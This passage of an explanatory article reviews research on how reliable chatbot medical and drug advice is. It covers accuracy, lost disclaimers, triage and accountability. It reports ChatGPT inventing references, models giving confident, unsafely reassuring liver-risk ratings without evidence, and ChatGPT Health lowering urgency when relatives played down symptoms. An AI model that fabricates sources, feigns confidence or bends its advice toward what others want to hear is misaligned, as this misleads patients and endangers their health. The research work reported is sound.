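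| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers found the accurate AI answers more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. The other differences from the doctors' answers could be due to chance. Treating "valid" as high confidence gives an AUC of 0.54 for telling accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The paper's title implies that people were wrong to rate AI answers as highly as doctors'. This is only partly fair, because the researchers didn't divide the doctors' answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Other physicians who rated the AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. So readers may have been roughly right about the AI answers as a group and wrong mainly about which ones to believe.

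Some of the doctors' answers were also hard to read. One patient asked whether medical marijuana would interact with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker that performed 87% of the patient's heartbeats. The doctor began by objecting that pacemakers don't "perform" heartbeats. GPT-3 replied that research on such interactions was limited and advised asking a health care provider. On another question, GPT-3 gave a misleading hedge, saying that a certain lung operation might help with air trapped under the skin but that this wasn't guaranteed. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drain.

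The source label generally had little effect. In a third experiment, 100 people found accurate AI answers more trustworthy when the label named a doctor as the source, but not inaccurate ones. Physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated those answers lower than the doctors' answers. The blind raters were different people, so individual opinions may explain some of the difference between the two groups' ratings.

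### Questions that pharmacists had already answered

Becker's Hospital Review's *Most of ChatGPT's answers to drug questions are wrong* describes a Long Island University study that ran from 2022 to 2023. Only 10 of ChatGPT's 39 answers were satisfactory. Of the rest, 11 didn't address the question, 10 were false and 12 were incomplete, with some counted in more than one category. ChatGPT also sometimes invented references.

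The researchers began with 45 questions but dropped those with too little published evidence to answer properly. The dropped questions would have been the best test of whether ChatGPT could say that nobody knows the answer.

A German comparison, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used 70 questions that health professionals sent to a drug information centre in Hannover in 2023. Three evaluators who didn't know the source of each answer all preferred the physicians' answers to those of ChatGPT-3.5 and found more factual errors in ChatGPT's. Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced.

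By 2025, results depended more on the kind of question. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* tested the three chatbots on drug questions in Thai, with four questions in each category. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, was fully correct on general product information and side effects. All three chatbots did poorly on medicines for children, herbal and dietary supplements, and the forms a drug comes in. None of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini were rated incomplete, so a reader who judged them by their thoroughness would have had no warning that some were wrong.

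In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how newer models answer when evidence is missing. In June 2026 they asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models how likely each of 47 drugs was to injure the liver. Each model answered once from memory and once from a packet of research abstracts, and the researchers repeated the exercise three times. For 38 of the drugs, the packet contained no direct evidence about liver injury.

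When answering from memory, the models declined to judge those 38 drugs only 5% to 33% of the time, depending on the model, but with the packet they declined every time. The second result reflects instruction-following more than insight, because the prompt included the number of relevant studies in the packet and a requirement to abstain or express uncertainty if there were none.

Answering from memory wasn't always a mistake, since a model may have learned about a drug from sources outside the packet. It is more worrying that the models still gave a judgement from memory at least half the time for 25 new or little-known drugs with limited public evidence. One model did so 92% of the time. Some models gave confident low-risk ratings to drugs that reference databases list as harmful to the liver. Experts who reviewed a selection of answers thought a low rating could be reasonable, but that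 the wording was sometimes unsafely reassuring.

### The disappearing disclaimer

Chatbots used to say more often that they weren't doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

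Those averages make the fall look steadier than it was. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, which accounts for most of the 2024 figure. The other eight models from that year must have averaged only about 1%. Disclaimers were never common on drug questions, where even the 2022 model gave them 0.3% of the time.

Dropping a general disclaimer probably changes users' trust very little, because such notices had little effect in the experiments described earlier. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Models already did this to some extent with medical images. GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer in its answers for 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of those most suggestive of cancer. Users can learn from such a disclaimer that the matter is serious, but not whether the answer is likely to be wrong.

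"Consult your doctor" didn't count as a disclaimer, so answers without one could still contain useful cautions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) includes a reply that ChatGPT gave in July 2026 to someone who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The reply doesn't say that ChatGPT isn't a doctor, but it lists seven reasons to seek urgent care, including blood in the vomit and being unable to keep fluids down for more than six to eight hours, and that list is more useful to a patient than a disclaimer.

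### Professional practice, step by step

Doctors and pharmacists do more than give an answer. The table compares current chatbots with what good professional practice requires.

| Step | Do chatbots do it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing facts | Partly, and more when told to | May miss the fact that matters most |
| Separate severity from strength of evidence | Can be asked to | May rate a risk confidently without evidence |
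| Say what would change the advice | Yes | Often comes after a long block of advice |
| Refer the person on | Yes | Sometimes not urgently enough |
| Follow up | Not in an ordinary chat | Depends on the user coming back |
| Answer for errors | Cannot | No professional licence at stake |

**Asking for missing facts.** In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors needed only the referral letter and the patient's account to reach the diagnosis that was eventually accepted for 66 of 80 new outpatients. To test whether chatbots collect such an account, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a vague message and become alarming later. In one, a person who thinks they have food poisoning turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose, which can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

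They ran each case on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In half the runs, they gave the model a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, correct dangerous plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

| What the model did | No instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before learning anything more | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
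| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The instruction changed the order of the conversation, but the models could still miss the decisive fact. In a further test, another model played the patient and revealed medical facts only in reply to questions. Before the script disclosed the skipped insulin, the patient revealed the diabetes in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The models did better with a sore calf that might have been caused by a blood clot, where the patient revealed a recent long car journey in all six runs.

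These numbers are small, and no doctors took the same test. Pharmacists can also look up a regular customer's other medicines, while a chatbot usually depends on what its user is willing to type. In Pew's 2026 survey, 26% of health users were not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, sharing personal health information with a chatbot.

Shi and colleagues asked models to report the severity of a drug's risk, the evidence for it and their own confidence as separate items, and the models could provide all three. When the prompt included graded evidence, 91% to 100% of the answers that cited it matched the supplied grade. This doesn't show that a model can judge for itself how strong a study is, because the grade was already in the prompt.

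Chatbots seem to be weaker at this without such prompting. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, raters assessed answers to questions from health professionals' continuing education. More than 90% of ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable in seven of ten areas, but neither it nor GPT-5 exceeded 90% for recognising uncertainty. A pharmacist who consults a database at least sees separate ratings for severity and evidence, although disagreements between databases show that those ratings may be only one panel's opinion.

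Chatbots are often good at saying what would change their advice. ChatGPT's reply about vomiting covered what doctors' safety-netting should cover, including when to expect an improvement and which signs mean the patient should see a doctor. Many hospital doctors give similar advice but don't mention that the diagnosis itself might be wrong. However, ChatGPT's reply put the warning signs after advice about sips of water and plain toast, and the questions about other illnesses at the end, where someone who felt very sick might never reach them.

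Chatbots readily tell people to see a doctor, but they can get the urgency wrong. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited by Hua and colleagues, ChatGPT Health advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds that its recommendation would change were much higher when family or friends played down the symptoms, and the changes were mostly towards less urgent care.

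Other results are better. In Hua and colleagues' four cases, the final advice was usually cautious, and one model classified a stomach ache as an emergency before it had any information about where the pain was or how bad it was. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found no severe underestimates of urgency among its leading models. But only 26 of its 300 test messages were emergencies, so a model that made no such errors in the test could still severely underestimate the urgency of about 11% of emergencies.

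Pharmacists' standard routine ends with checking whether the advice worked. In an ordinary chat, there is no follow-up unless the user writes again. A developer could have the chatbot send a message the next day, but a user who had gone to hospital might not reply. Doctors don't always learn what happened to their patients either.

Doctors and pharmacists answer for their errors, and a regulator can stop them from practising. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from August 2026, cites Montastruc and colleagues' conclusion that language models lack the regulatory accountability needed to work alone on drug safety. A court might hold the company behind a chatbot responsible, but no individual has checked the answer and risked their own licence on it. The risk of losing a licence gives professionals a reason to look something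 up before sounding sure, though it can also lead them to hedge for their own protection.

### When too little trust does harm

Many people who ask chatbots health questions are unable or reluctant to see a doctor. HealthDay (2026) reported that among Americans who had used AI for health information in the past month, 27% didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% couldn't. According to PBS, roughly two in ten had no time to make an appointment, and similar shares had felt dismissed by a provider or were too embarrassed to talk to a person. A chatbot is available at any hour, explains the evidence at whatever length the user wants, and answers repeated questions without impatience.

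A chatbot may give better advice than a professional on some points. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54), appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96) and expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22). The experts were better interviewers, and they outscored the strongest specialised medical model by 37 percentage points on objective measures of clinical skill. As in the Oxford experiment, the models were weakest at getting the necessary information from a person.

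People who dismiss chatbots altogether will therefore reject some good advice, as the Oxford participants did when they ignored correct diagnoses. How much harm this does depends on the advice. Suppose a chatbot advises someone with chest pain to go to hospital, and an unnecessary trip would do one fiftieth as much harm as a necessary one would do good. By the earlier rule for acting on an answer, going is worthwhile if the advice has more than about a 2% chance of being right. If the advice is to stay at home, and missing an emergency would do 50 times as much harm as avoiding an unnecessary trip would do good, the user should be about 98% sure before relying on it.

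Users who discount all of a chatbot's medical advice equally will ignore warnings that deserve attention, and those who believe all of it will accept reassurance that isn't safe enough. The same thresholds apply to a doctor's reassurance, which may be no better grounded, as the internists' overconfidence on hard cases showed.
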